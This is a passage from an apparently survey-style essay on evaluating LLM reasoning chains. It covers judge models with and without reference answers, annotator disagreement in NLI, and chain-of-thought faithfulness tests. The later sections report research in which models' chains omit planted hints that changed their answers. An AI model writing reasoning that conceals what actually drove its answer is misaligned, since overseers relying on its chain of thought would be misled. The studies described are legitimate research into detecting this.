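The best evidence for withholding references comes from an experiment by Yeadon and colleagues, who varied the answer shown to judge models but kept the reasoning chains the same. They showed seven judges 82 physics chains with wrong final answers, alongside the true answers, which were marked as known to be correct. When they replaced each true answer with the chain's own wrong one, marked in the same way, the share of chains that the judges flagged as faulty fell by 65.9 percentage points. The false reference was also worse than none, since the share was 38.9 points lower than when the judges saw no answer.

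Judges even passed chains whose first false step they had correctly identified. In 177 cases, a judge that saw no answer identified exactly that step. When given the true answer, the judges passed the chain in only 2 of these cases, but when given the chain's own answer, they passed it in 98. Stronger judges were also affected. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83.3% of the chains when it saw no answer and 19.2% when it saw the chain's own answer.

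In the reverse experiment mentioned earlier, Yeadon and colleagues paired each of 50 sound chains with a wrong answer certified as correct, taken from another model's attempt at the same question. Flagging rose by 0.580, and 82.9% of the new flags placed the error at an interior step. A reader of these verdicts would see a specific criticism of reasoning that had not changed.

Yeadon and colleagues accept that it was reasonable for the judges to defer to the reference answer, since their instructions described it as known to be correct. But they object that the score then mixes checking the argument with checking the answer. To show how much checking the answer can contribute, they imagine a judge that reads only the last line and flags a chain whenever its answer differs from the reference. On their data, this judge's average accuracy would be 0.888, compared with 0.796 for the real judges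 given true answers, even though it would never catch a false step in a chain with a correct answer.

False references also occur outside experiments. Yeadon and colleagues closely examined 99 physics questions and judged the reference answers to 16 of them incorrect or physically flawed. They corrected those they kept. Their experiment used only final answers, and a full worked solution might mislead less because a judge could check it. But they cite their own earlier work, in which corrupted reference solutions led models to mark correct physics as wrong.

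### Judges that do better with references

Research on grading proofs suggests the opposite. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had experts grade 435 model-written proofs for 145 competition problems on a scale from 0 to 7. Six models then graded the same proofs with different materials. The table shows the average error in points for four of the models.

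| Grader | No materials | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.680 | 1.330 | 1.069 | 0.964 |
| GPT-5 | 1.708 | 1.400 | 1.018 | 1.055 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.107 | 1.910 | 1.142 | 1.342 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.842 | 2.736 | 1.298 | 1.357 |

Giving o3 both the marking scheme and the reference solution cut its error by 43%. The other five graders did best with the marking scheme alone, and the reference solution alone hardly helped DeepSeek-R1. As with *REFGRADER*, most of the improvement comes from the scheme.

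The human graders had used the same marking schemes. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote these from the reference solutions, although Ma and colleagues at one point describe them as human schemes. To see how much the choice of scheme mattered, they gave o3 the reference solution with each of three schemes. Its error was 0.964 with the scheme the human graders had used, 1.156 with a new one that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote from the same prompt, and 1.196 with one that o3 wrote.

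The error was 1.330 with the reference solution alone. Adding the original scheme reduced it by 0.366, but adding the new one reduced it by only 0.174, so about half the benefit came from dividing up the points as the human graders did. The rest of the benefit is harder to dismiss, because even o3's own scheme, together with the reference solution, left the error well below 1.680.

The materials also helped o3 detect false steps. Without them, it overrated proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points by an average of 1.7 points. It gave one proof 7 points and called it essentially correct. With the materials, it found that an inequality in the proof fails for some values, and gave it 1 point. A good judge should have caught that error without a reference, because the step was simply false.

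When o3 graded proofs without any materials, it overrated those for problems it could not solve by an average of 1.4 points. We would expect this if judges use their own solutions as references, as *Competence, Not Accuracy* assumes. If they do, a judge without a written reference would still rely on its own solution, which may be wrong and which nobody can inspect.

A newer study, *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller benefit from giving models a reference. The researchers planted errors in solutions to six olympiad problems and had models grade the resulting 48 proofs. They measured agreement with human grades using weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones. On average, agreement was 0.06 higher when the models had a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without them, no model's agreement with human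 grades exceeded 0.53, while two human experts reached 0.76 with each other. Some smaller models did better without the materials because they could not follow the reference solution.

Ospanov and colleagues made the flawed proofs by altering the reference solutions, so every proof followed the reference's route and a grader could look for differences between the two. Even under these conditions, which were close to ideal for using a reference, the average gain was only 0.06. That gain may not carry over to proofs that take a different route.

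### When a reference is worth having

The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to, because the judges had different tasks. Yeadon and colleagues asked their judges whether a chain contained a false step and where. Ma and colleagues asked theirs how many points a proof deserved, and many of the proofs were incomplete.

Reference-free scoring has difficulty assigning partial credit. In the pens problem, a chain that stops at 2.25 pounds a pen and one that only repeats the question both score perfectly on validity, since neither contains a false step. As with the unfinished proofs discussed earlier, an evaluator needs to have a route to the answer in mind to see that the first chain is halfway there.

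Grading against a reference can also give too little credit for progress by another route. The experts who reviewed the marking schemes for Ma and colleagues complained that the schemes usually gave partial credit for steps in the official solution, but not for weaker yet meaningful results reached by other approaches. Using several references would help.

The error rate of the references also matters, but a few wrong ones do not cancel the benefit. On the physics chains with wrong answers, showing judges the true answer raised flagging by about 0.27 compared with showing no answer, while showing them the chain's own answer lowered it by 0.389. If one reference answer in six were wrong and always matched the chain's mistake, judges with references would still flag more of these chains than judges without, by roughly 5/6 × 0.27 − 1/6 × 0.389 = 0.16.

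But nearly all of that benefit could come from comparing final answers, which doesn't require a judge of reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues found no evidence that showing judges the true answer helped with chains that have correct answers but false steps. Evaluators look at steps largely to catch these chains, so they lose little by hiding the answer from the judge. Yeadon and colleagues recommend always including a condition in which judges see no answer, and giving judges a false answer as an easy test of how much they depend on the one they're shown.

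Whether judges are good enough to work alone depends heavily on the model. Without the true answer, Claude Fable 5 averaged 0.844 accuracy on the physics chains, while the two weakest judges scored about 0.53, barely better than guessing. Even with the true answer, the judges pinpointed the first false step in only 38% of flawed chains on average.

### Redundant or relevant by which route?

Reference-free methods can still favor a particular route through criteria other than correctness. ReasonEval treats a correct step as redundant if it makes no progress, but what counts as progress depends on the route the chain is following. One family of models scored high on redundancy because its solutions often began by restating the problem. Many teachers would encourage this, and it may help a reader check that the model understood the question.

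Judging relevance raises a similar problem. In *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (Do, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), mathematics teachers judged whether each step was relevant and whether it was coherent, meaning that it followed from earlier steps. A relevant step had to address "a necessary part of the solution". No intermediate result is necessary in the pens problem, because Route B works without the 36 and Route A works without the 2.25. An annotator could accept any step that some valid route needs, but would then have to know the routes.

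Do and colleagues also had judge models assess each step from the question and the preceding steps alone, so later steps could not influence the verdict. This is sensible for correctness, but to assess relevance the judge has to predict what the chain will do next. When GPT-4o judged solutions to competition problems this way, its F1 against the human labels was 0.820 for correctness, 0.711 for relevance and 0.696 for coherence. The low coherence score is as worrying as the relevance score because coherence is central to reference-free scoring.

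An evaluator can avoid the problem of relevance by scoring only validity, as Yeadon and colleagues do when they don't count irrelevant but true statements as errors. But a model could then pad its chain with multiplication tables without lowering its score. The evaluator could instead call a step redundant if no later step relies on it, which the relations in the support search could help establish. This test wouldn't favor any particular route, but it would still count a final check by Route B as redundant.

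None of these scores measures process faithfulness, since a model that copied 27 from a hint can still write out a valid route. Even the support search, which traces how steps depend on one another, shows only which dependencies the text could justify. If a chain reaches 27 by Route A, checks it by Route B and then states the answer, either calculation can support that last line, and the search needs to find only one. The model may have relied on the other, on both or on neither.

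## The case for keeping annotator disagreement in the score

Researchers who use a judge without references still have to check its verdicts against people's, and competent people often disagree. Adjudication would reduce these verdicts to one, but some researchers prefer to keep the disagreement in the score, because a single label doesn't show whether everyone agreed or two people out of five had good reasons to object. They instead use a label distribution, which records the share of annotators who chose each label.

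This view comes from research on natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. An annotator reads a premise and a hypothesis, then chooses entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if it makes it false, and neutral if it does neither. Datasets used to record one correct label for each pair of sentences. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes how this practice became hard to defend once researchers asked more people. One team had 50 people label nearly 500 pairs. Another collected 100 labels for each of about 3,000 pairs, and annotators still disagreed on most of those pairs. Deciding whether a reasoning step follows from earlier steps is a similar task, so the argument carries over fairly naturally.

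### One label, several reasons

In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) asked people to explain the labels they chose. Their dataset, LiveNLI, has 1,415 explanations for 122 premise-hypothesis pairs, with at least ten annotators each. In one pair, the premise is that the speaker gets sick of winter because everything looks so dead, and the hypothesis is that the speaker is sick of summer. The label distribution for this pair is 0.65 contradiction and 0.35 neutral.

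One annotator chose contradiction because the speaker is talking about winter, not summer. Another also chose contradiction, but reasoned that someone who hates dead foliage probably loves summer, when everything is alive. A third chose neutral, because the same person might complain about the heat in summer. The label distribution records the third annotator's disagreement but counts the first two together, even though they read the sentences differently. Jiang and colleagues found 16 such cases, in about 13% of the pairs.

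Annotators could choose several labels if they were unsure. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023), an earlier paper on the same data, reports that 83% of responses contained only one label. Most of the variation was therefore between annotators who had each decided on one label.

In *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (October 2025), Hong, Chen and colleagues sorted the explanations in LiveNLI and in Weber-Genzel and colleagues' VariErr dataset into eight categories of reasoning. One category covers explanations that note something the premise doesn't mention, and another covers inferences from general knowledge. They then compared explanations for premise-hypothesis pairs that the same four people had labelled. In LiveNLI, 62% of the possible pairings of explanations shared a category when all four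 people chose the same label, and 60% did when they split evenly between two labels. Agreement on the label was therefore almost no guide to agreement on the reasoning. It was a better guide in VariErr, where the figures were 76% and 56%.

Hong and colleagues also found that annotators who shared a category usually shared a label, and that sharing a label was a weaker sign of sharing a category. Part of this asymmetry follows from the categories themselves, since an annotator who objects that the premise doesn't mention something will nearly always choose neutral.

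*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) gave annotators a premise first as text and later as the photograph that the text described. On the 170 items where the pattern of disagreement changed, the study compared each annotator's two explanations. Annotators kept their label in 391 of the 850 comparisons, and in 157 of those (about 40%) they changed their rationale. But each comparison is between one person's responses to different evidence, so the study doesn't show how often two people who read the same text have different reasons.

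All of this research concerns explanations of a sentence or two, not long model chains. The researchers chose 110 of LiveNLI's 122 pairs because earlier annotators had disagreed about them, so its 13% isn't a general rate even for short explanations. It would be unwise to assume a similar figure for the steps of a chain.

Annotators can give the same label for different reasons, and this matters for reasoning chains. Suppose five annotators accept the step "36 less a quarter is 27". Three have done the subtraction, and two have noticed that 27 matches the answer they were given. The labels are unanimous, but only three of the five annotators have checked the step.

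### How a majority label changes the ranking

An earlier example concerned a step that calls an animal a predator when the passage says only that it has prey. Suppose three of five annotators accept this step and two reject it. One evaluator gives a probability of 0.6 that the step is supported, and another gives 0.99.

Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, ran a competition for systems that predict human disagreement. For labels without a natural order, they measured the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares of annotators choosing each label. If 60% of annotators choose "supported" and 40% choose "unsupported", the target is 0.6 and 0.4, whereas using the majority label would make it 1 and 0.

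| Evaluator's probability of "supported" | Distance from the majority label | Distance from the label distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.80 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 | 0.39 + 0.39 = 0.78 |

The confident evaluator scores almost perfectly against the majority label but poorly against the distribution of annotators' labels. If the evaluators gave only yes-or-no answers, both would answer yes and get the same score against the majority label.

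The right ranking depends on what the probability is meant to estimate. If it is the chance that a competent reader will accept the step, 0.6 is the better answer. If it is the chance that the step meets a written rule, and the rule clearly covers the case, two annotators misapplied the rule and 0.99 may be justified.

The competition's second task was to predict each annotator's label. A system's scores on the two tasks can be very different. Suppose annotators 1, 2 and 3 out of five accept the step, but a system predicts that 3, 4 and 5 will. Its predicted distribution is exactly right, but it is wrong about four of the five annotators. An evaluator who wants to know what kind of reader objects to a step would need this second score.

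### When the shares count routes

Now suppose five annotators each write out a solution to the pens problem. Three take Route A and two take Route B. If an evaluator scores a chain against all five solutions and takes the average, a chain that follows Route B gets

3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 1 = 0.4

and a chain that follows Route A gets 0.6. Yet Route B is fully valid, and the best-of-references score would give it 1. In the predator example, a share of 0.4 meant that two people had rejected the step. Here nobody has rejected anything, and 0.4 means only that two people happened to write Route B. The first is uncertainty about a label, and the second is a plurality of routes. Averaging treats them as the same thing.

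*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes a closely related problem, in which raters usually have to choose one option even when they find several reasonable. The alternative is to let them mark every option they would accept. The table applies this to the two routes.

| What the annotators think | Each must choose one | Each marks all they accept |
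|---|---|---|
| All five accept both routes, but three prefer A | A 3, B 2 | A 5, B 5 |
| Three accept only A, and two accept only B | A 3, B 2 | A 3, B 2 |

Forced choices look identical in the two cases. Guerdan and colleagues prove that even if raters never make mistakes, nobody can work out from forced choices alone which options the raters would accept, unless the list of options covers every combination. Adding "both" to the list can be enough to fix this.

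They also show that the missing information can change which judge model looks best. They took existing ratings of online comments, in which people had chosen between "toxic" and an option that combined "not toxic" with "hard to say". Assuming that none of the people who chose the combined option would also have accepted "toxic", Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the best of five judges and matched the human raters' decisions on 61% of comments. Assuming that 30% of them would have accepted it, Mistral Small was the best, at 84%, and Sonnet fell to 55%. These models are now old, but the result still matters because the problem lies in the human ratings.

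People accept some answers that they would not have given, but far from all of them. For VariErr, Weber-Genzel and colleagues had four annotators label 500 NLI pairs, with a one-sentence reason for each label, and later had them judge whether one another's reasons made sense. At least two of the other three annotators accepted 82.8% of the reasons. This overstates their tolerance, because many of the reasons supported a label they had chosen themselves. Beyond one label per pair, there were 378 additional labels, and at least 142 of these (38%) had a reason that most of the other annotators accepted.

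### Human agreement as the yardstick

If the annotators disagree, no evaluator can match all of them, so a reasonable standard is for it to agree with them about as well as they agree with one another. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour by AI systems, applied this standard to a judge model that decided whether responses broke a rule. The judge nearly met it, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 between the judge and the six annotators, compared with 0.76 between pairs of annotators.

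Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this into a formal test. It needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 examples. The researcher leaves out one annotator and checks, on each example, whether the model or that annotator agrees with more of the others. A tie counts for both. After repeating this for every annotator, the researcher tests whether the model does significantly better than each of them, with a small allowance in its favour because it is cheaper. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

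Three annotators accept the predator step and two reject it, so an evaluator that accepts it never loses a comparison. If the researcher leaves out someone who accepted the step, the evaluator and that person both agree with two of the remaining four. If the researcher leaves out someone who rejected it, the evaluator agrees with three of the four and that person with only one. An evaluator that rejects the step ties with every annotator. But if all five annotators accept a step, an evaluator that rejects it loses all five comparisons. Supporters of label distributions want this kind of test, which is stricter on steps that annotators agree about than on steps that divide them.

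Results should be easier to interpret if researchers report them separately for contested and uncontested cases. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) used five annotators for each item, and all five agreed on only about 25% of items. A judge model's agreement with the winning label depended heavily on how many annotators had chosen that label, which an average over all items would hide.

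Human judgments can also be a poor standard for process faithfulness. When Levy and colleagues asked readers which sentences in a chain affected later ones, the readers did little better than chance. A judge could agree with them perfectly and still give almost no information about how the model reached its answer. Keeping five people's opinions is little better than keeping one if none of them can see the process.

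### Telling error from variation

Critics can fairly object that some of the disagreement is error. If two out of five annotators misread a step, keeping their labels preserves the mistake, and the evaluator that correctly assigned 0.99 is penalized. In LiveNLI, for example, the explanations in six responses showed that the annotators had misread the sentences.

VariErr addresses the problem by asking annotators to check their own work. At least a month after labelling, the four annotators saw every label and reason for each pair, with the names removed, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error if everyone who had given it later rejected their own reasons for it. By this definition, 129 of the 878 different labels (about 15%) were errors.

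One was an obvious slip. The premise was about Jesuits in Asia, but the annotator's reason for choosing entailment was that the speaker "does not understand", which is unrelated. All four annotators, including the one who wrote it, rejected this reason.

Krippendorff's alpha was 0.35 for the original labels. It rose to 0.50 when the researchers kept only labels that the original annotators still stood by, and to 0.69 when they kept only those that most of the other annotators accepted. The second rise means less, because removing labels that other annotators reject is bound to increase agreement. The number of different labels per pair is more informative. It averaged 1.76 before the check and 1.50 after the annotators withdrew their own mistakes, so about two-thirds of the surplus over one label per pair remained.

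Even a withdrawn label isn't always an error. In one VariErr item, the premise is that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as 5 dollars. An annotator first called this a contradiction and later rejected their own reason for the label, but two of the other three annotators thought the reason made sense. The annotator may have noticed a mistake, or may have found someone else's reason more persuasive. VariErr counts the label as an error either way.

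Another approach is to look for patterns, since random slips shouldn't form any. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, trained a program to recognise which of VariErr's four annotators had written a label and explanation. It was right 57.3% of the time from a single example, against 25% for guessing, and 96.4% from the average of 50. The annotators clearly have stable habits, but these include the length of their explanations and how often they use words like "might", and a person can also be consistently wrong.

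In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) tried to separate four sources of disagreement statistically: items that are hard for everyone, annotators' lasting tendencies, momentary slips, and lasting differences in how people interpret particular items. On VariErr, they modelled whether one annotator would accept another's label. The largest source of variation was who was judging (standard deviation 1.08 on the model's scale), followed by the difficulty of the item (0.97) and the particular combination of labeller and judge (0.48).

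Chew and colleagues conclude that the dataset fits individual interpretations better than a single shared truth. That seems a little strong, given how much depended on the pair and that there were only four annotators. Some annotators may also have applied a stricter threshold than others while sharing the same interpretation. Chew and colleagues caution that their evidence doesn't prove that several answers are right. Two annotators may agree because they share a bad rule of thumb, or because they are both experts and the others are not.

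They sensibly advise researchers to clarify the items and instructions if most disagreement comes from items that everyone finds hard, in which case a single label is enough. If the disagreement comes from lasting differences between annotators, they advise keeping the distribution of labels.

Expert review can also separate errors from real ambiguity. *CEI* (Chun, Sussman and colleagues, March 2026) is a benchmark in which people infer a speaker's emotion from an ambiguous remark. Three annotators labelled each of the 300 scenarios. The researchers first checked the format of the records, then flagged 2.6% of the labels for signs of carelessness, such as answers given in under three seconds. They sent scenarios with low agreement to an expert instead of deleting them. The expert looked for misreadings, chose a label, and marked a scenario as ambiguous if there was no principled way to decide.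 The researchers also released all the individual labels.

In one scenario, someone whose sibling keeps skipping chores says, "Oh, it's fine, go ahead and go". The three annotators chose sadness, surprise and joy. The expert chose sadness because of the growing resentment, but users of the dataset can see that two annotators read it differently.

This is a good way to handle disputed cases, but CEI's evidence that the disagreements are meaningful is weaker. Kappa was only 0.21 overall, and for remarks that change the subject it was 0.06, hardly distinguishable from chance. The researchers point out that when annotators disagreed, 31.4% of the pairs of emotions they chose were neighbours on a standard wheel of emotions. Chance would give 28.6%, and with 608 disagreements the gap could easily be luck. The disagreement preserved in the dataset could therefore be mostly noise.

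VariErr's method looks like the more promising of the two for reasoning steps, because annotators can often recognise an arithmetic slip when they see it again. Researchers could ask annotators to recheck both the label and the reason, then keep whatever disagreement remains.

### Cost and training

All this takes a lot of work. VariErr's annotators each spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, for a total of 164 hours for 500 pairs, or roughly 20 minutes per pair. If each step of a chain took as long, a ten-step chain would need more than three hours. Physicists' time would also cost more than that of VariErr's annotators, most of whom were master's students.

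A few annotators give only a rough estimate of how readers' judgments are distributed. If 60% of competent readers would accept a step, the share among five of them has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 5), or about 0.22. Even if the true share were 80%, five annotators would split three to two in favour about one time in five. An evaluator that outputs 0.6 may therefore match the sample but not readers in general. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 96 annotators per step.

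Researchers who mainly want to collect different reasons need fewer people. In LiveNLI, the variety of words in the explanations levelled off after about five explanations for a label. Better questions can also reduce the number of ratings needed. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, one rating per item was as useful as three for choosing a judge if raters could say that more than one answer was reasonable. Because Calderon and colleagues' test needs at most 100 examples, researchers could use several annotators on a sample and one on the rest.

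A reward can be a fraction, although defenders of adjudication argue that training needs a definite target. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that because a classifier already produces probabilities, researchers should train it on the share of annotators who chose each label, without first reducing those shares to one label. A step that three out of five annotators accept would then have a target of 0.6. Anyone who needs a yes or no can apply a cut-off to the shares. Three out of five passes a cut-off of one half but fails one of two thirds. Guerdan and colleagues treat the cut-off as a policy choice. Anyone who keeps the shares can change the cut-off later, whereas a majority label fixes it at one half.

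Developers need to know what the shares measure before using them as rewards. If a model earns 0.6 for Route A and 0.4 for Route B because 60% of annotators wrote Route A and 40% wrote Route B, it earns the most by always writing Route A, and training would gradually eliminate a valid method. If the annotators had marked every route they accept, both routes would probably earn 1.

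## The case for testing the model instead of comparing it with people

The four approaches so far all produce an opinion of the chain, whether from an adjudicator, the writers of several references, a judge model or five annotators who disagree. Some researchers consider this the wrong measure of process faithfulness, which concerns the model's own computation. If a model calculated the price of the pens by Route B, a chain that shows Route B is faithful even if every annotator would have used Route A. Disagreements among annotators then don't need to be resolved or preserved, because they are about how people would solve the problem. This view builds on Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that readers can judge only whether an explanation convinces them. Its supporters change the chain or the prompt and observe what the model does.

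### Cutting chains short, inserting mistakes and deleting steps

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues set the pattern for these experiments, using models that are now long out of date. They collected 100 chains for each question in eight multiple-choice tasks and split them into sentences, about four per chain. In one test, they asked the model for an answer after the first sentence of a chain, then after the second, and so on. If the model already gave its final answer after one sentence, the later sentences did not change it.

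In another test, a model rewrote one sentence of a chain of reasoning to include a mistake. The original model then continued from that sentence, with the rest of the chain discarded, and gave an answer. One question says that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four, and asks what share of the population owns at least four. The original chain multiplied the two figures and got 7.2%. When the altered sentence said 20% instead of 24%, the model evidently used the altered figure, since it got 6%. It found no such option and chose 4.67%.

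Reliance on the chain varied greatly between tasks. Chains changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% on three sets of school science questions. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after writing a chain more often than one with 175 billion. This makes sense if the larger model could already answer more of the questions without a chain.

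A model can rely on its chain and still give an unchanged answer. Suppose the evaluator inserts "12 × 3 = 38" into the pens chain, and the model continues "Wait, 12 × 3 is 36" and gets 27. Under the test, this counts as evidence against reliance on the chain, although the model made the correction in the chain. More generally, Lanham and colleagues acknowledged that they had no separate way to find out how the model really reasoned, and so could not know how much weight each test deserved.

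In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (March 2026), Basu and Chakraborty removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning chains of 16 models. They defined "necessity" as the share of removals that changed the answer, and "sufficiency" as the share of sentences that let the model recover the answer when shown alone. On grade-school mathematics, necessity was 8.8% for GPT-5.4, 4.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 87.5% for o4-mini. They concluded that most models write decorative reasoning and that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks leads models to use their steps.

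The o4-mini figures look suspect. When the model classified film reviews as positive or negative, necessity was 88.3% and sufficiency 1.6%. The prompt still contained the review, and there were only two possible answers, so even guessing would have recovered the original answer about half the time. A rate of 1.6% suggests that many replies were blank or unreadable and that the scoring program counted them as changed answers. Such errors can account for most of a score. On another task, Claude Opus's necessity fell from 73% to 3.5% after Basu and Chakraborty corrected the program that extracts answers.

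### Planted hints

Ablation tests whether the answer depends on the chain. Planting a hint tests whether the chain discloses one cause, which the evaluator knows about because they put it there.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, asked models a multiple-choice question, first without a hint and then with one pointing to a wrong option. The hint might be someone's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given before, or metadata attached to the question. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint presumably caused the switch, and the chain counts as faithful if it states this. Suppose a model answers 27 to the pens problem, then switches to 28.80 when told that a professor favours 28.80. If its new chain divides 36 by 1.25 and never mentions the professor, it fails the test, and no reference decomposition is needed to judge this.

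Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions and found 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the chain of thought in each case acknowledged the hint's influence, and the share that did ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. When the hint was an answer the model had supposedly given before, the share was only 35.5%. Chen, Benton and colleagues had earlier reported rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1 with the same categories of hint.

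The evaluator also has to decide which text to search. A keyword count found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking and about 28.6% of their final answers. Whether a model appears to disclose the hint can therefore depend on whether the evaluator counts the explanation in its final answer as part of "the chain".

### Stated and actual dependence

A planted hint tests one cause of one answer. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, November 2026) proposed a measure that covers every step. It compares the dependence stated in the reasoning chain with the dependence observed in the model's behavior.

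First, a language model reads the chain and picks out a "support" for each step, meaning a smallest set of earlier steps from which, together with the question, the step follows. In Route A, the support for "36 less a quarter is 27" is "12 × 3 = 36". The researchers then record how strongly the model under test predicts each word of the step in three conditions: with the question and all the earlier steps, with the question and the support only, and with the question alone. In each condition the model also sees the words already written in the current step. Two quantities follow:

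D₁ = sum of KL(prediction from all earlier steps ‖ prediction from the support)

D₂ = sum of KL(prediction from the support ‖ prediction from the question alone)

unfaithfulness = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another and is zero when they are the same. The sums run over the words of all the steps and the answer, or over one step at a time for a local score. D₂ is the influence of the stated support, and D₁ is the further influence of earlier steps that the support leaves out. If the rest of the chain makes no difference once the model is given the support, unfaithfulness is 0.

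To test the measure, Liu and colleagues gave a model the answer from its own earlier response, told it that an expert considered this answer correct, and instructed it not to mention this hint. On competition mathematics, unfaithfulness at the answer rose from 0.031 to 0.050. The score for the whole chain did not rise, which they had expected because the hint concerned only the answer.

The measure rises where it should, but the cause of the increase is uncertain. The ratio rises if D₁ grows or D₂ shrinks. If the expert's endorsement stays in the prompt during scoring, the model can predict the answer from the prompt alone, so the stated support adds less and D₂ falls. D₁ covers only dependence on earlier steps, so it might not change if a model takes 27 straight from a hint in the question.

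The measure also reintroduces a reader's opinion, because someone has to decide what the chain states. Liu and colleagues used a language model for this and compared its output with that of two others. The three outputs agreed closely on which steps support which, with F1 between 0.92 and 0.95. However, the definition keeps only one support for each step, even when several would suffice.

Suppose a chain works out 27 by Route A, then again by Route B, and then gives the answer. Either calculation alone is enough to support the answer. Suppose also that the model ignores Route A, and that its probability of answering 27 is 0.98 with access to Route B and 0.5 without it. These invented figures give the following scores for the answer.

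| Support that the language model picks | D₁ | D₂ | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A's result | 0.60 | 0 | 1 |
| Route B's result | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

The model and the chain are the same in both rows, but the scores are at opposite ends of the scale. Agreement between the language models that pick the supports would not fix this, because they might all pick the first calculation. This is an extreme case, and most steps in a short chain probably have one obvious support. But the case arises whenever a model checks its work by another method.

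### Deciding whether a chain admits a hint

With planted hints, the reader's opinion matters when judging whether the chain admits the hint. As the opening section reported, Young's three automatic classifiers disagreed, giving overall rates from 69.7% to 82.6%. A phrase search backed by a panel of language models gave the highest rate and Claude Sonnet 4 gave the lowest, and the gap between them depends heavily on the kind of hint.

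| Hint | Search with panel | Claude Sonnet 4 | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Unethically obtained information | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| The grader | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |

These differences are systematic. When the hint was someone's opinion, the search with the panel accepted 883 chains that Claude rejected, while Claude accepted only 2 that the search rejected. In a typical example from Young, a model writes that the professor suggested B and that, after careful analysis, it also arrives at B. The search accepts this chain because it mentions the professor, but Claude rejects it because it gives the analysis, not the professor's suggestion, as the reason for the answer.

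The difference is reversed for metadata hints, where Claude counts more references to the hint than the phrase search does. In one chain of thought, the model writes that an answer fits "the expected format". The remark contains none of the search phrases, but Claude treats it as an indirect reference to the hint.

Young considers both readings defensible, since one tests whether the chain mentions the hint and the other whether it gives the hint as a reason. For process faithfulness, the stricter reading of the professor example seems better. The model gave a different answer before it saw the professor's opinion, so a chain that presents the model's agreement with the professor as a coincidence is misleading about what changed. But that argument depends on how someone interprets the sentence, which the experiment cannot settle.

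The choice of classifier also affects conclusions about models. OLMo-3.1-32B ranks ninth of the 12 under the search with the panel and third under Claude. Young had no human labels for these chains, and labels alone would not resolve the disagreement, because annotators would have to choose between the same two readings. He recommends applying at least two classifiers and reporting the range, which is sensible and close to what supporters of label distributions recommend for human annotators.

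### When leaving out a hint is incompleteness

People can agree that a chain omits a hint and still disagree about what the omission means. Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that planted-hint tests confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A chain compresses a model's many parallel operations into a sequence of sentences, so it has to leave things out. They applied other faithfulness tests to chains that the hint test had flagged as unfaithful, and for some models more than half of those chains passed.

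The first version of Zaman and Srivastava's paper (2025) gives separate results for three small models. The hint test flagged at least 80% of chains in every setting. Another test replaced the whole chain with three dots, and the chain passed if the answer changed. When the hint was a professor's opinion, roughly 20% to 40% of the flagged chains from Llama-3.2-3B passed this second test, as did mostly fewer than 20% of those from the other two models.

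The second test altered the model's parameters to make it unlearn one step of the chain at a time. A chain passed if unlearning any one step changed the answer the model gave without writing a chain. This is lenient, since a chain with ten steps has ten chances to pass. At least half of the testable chains from Llama-3.2-3B passed, as did at least half of those from Llama-3-8B in most settings, but fewer passed from Gemma-3-4B.

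The hint test may still be right about the chains it flagged, because the other tests measure something different. Barez and colleagues require both that the steps matter to the answer and that the chain discloses the critical causes. The dots and unlearning tests check the first condition, and the hint test checks the second. Suppose the professor's opinion leads a model to divide 36 by 1.25, the model relies on that division to answer 28.80, and the chain never mentions the professor. Replacing the chain with dots may well change the answer, which would show that the steps matter, but the chain would still fail the second condition.

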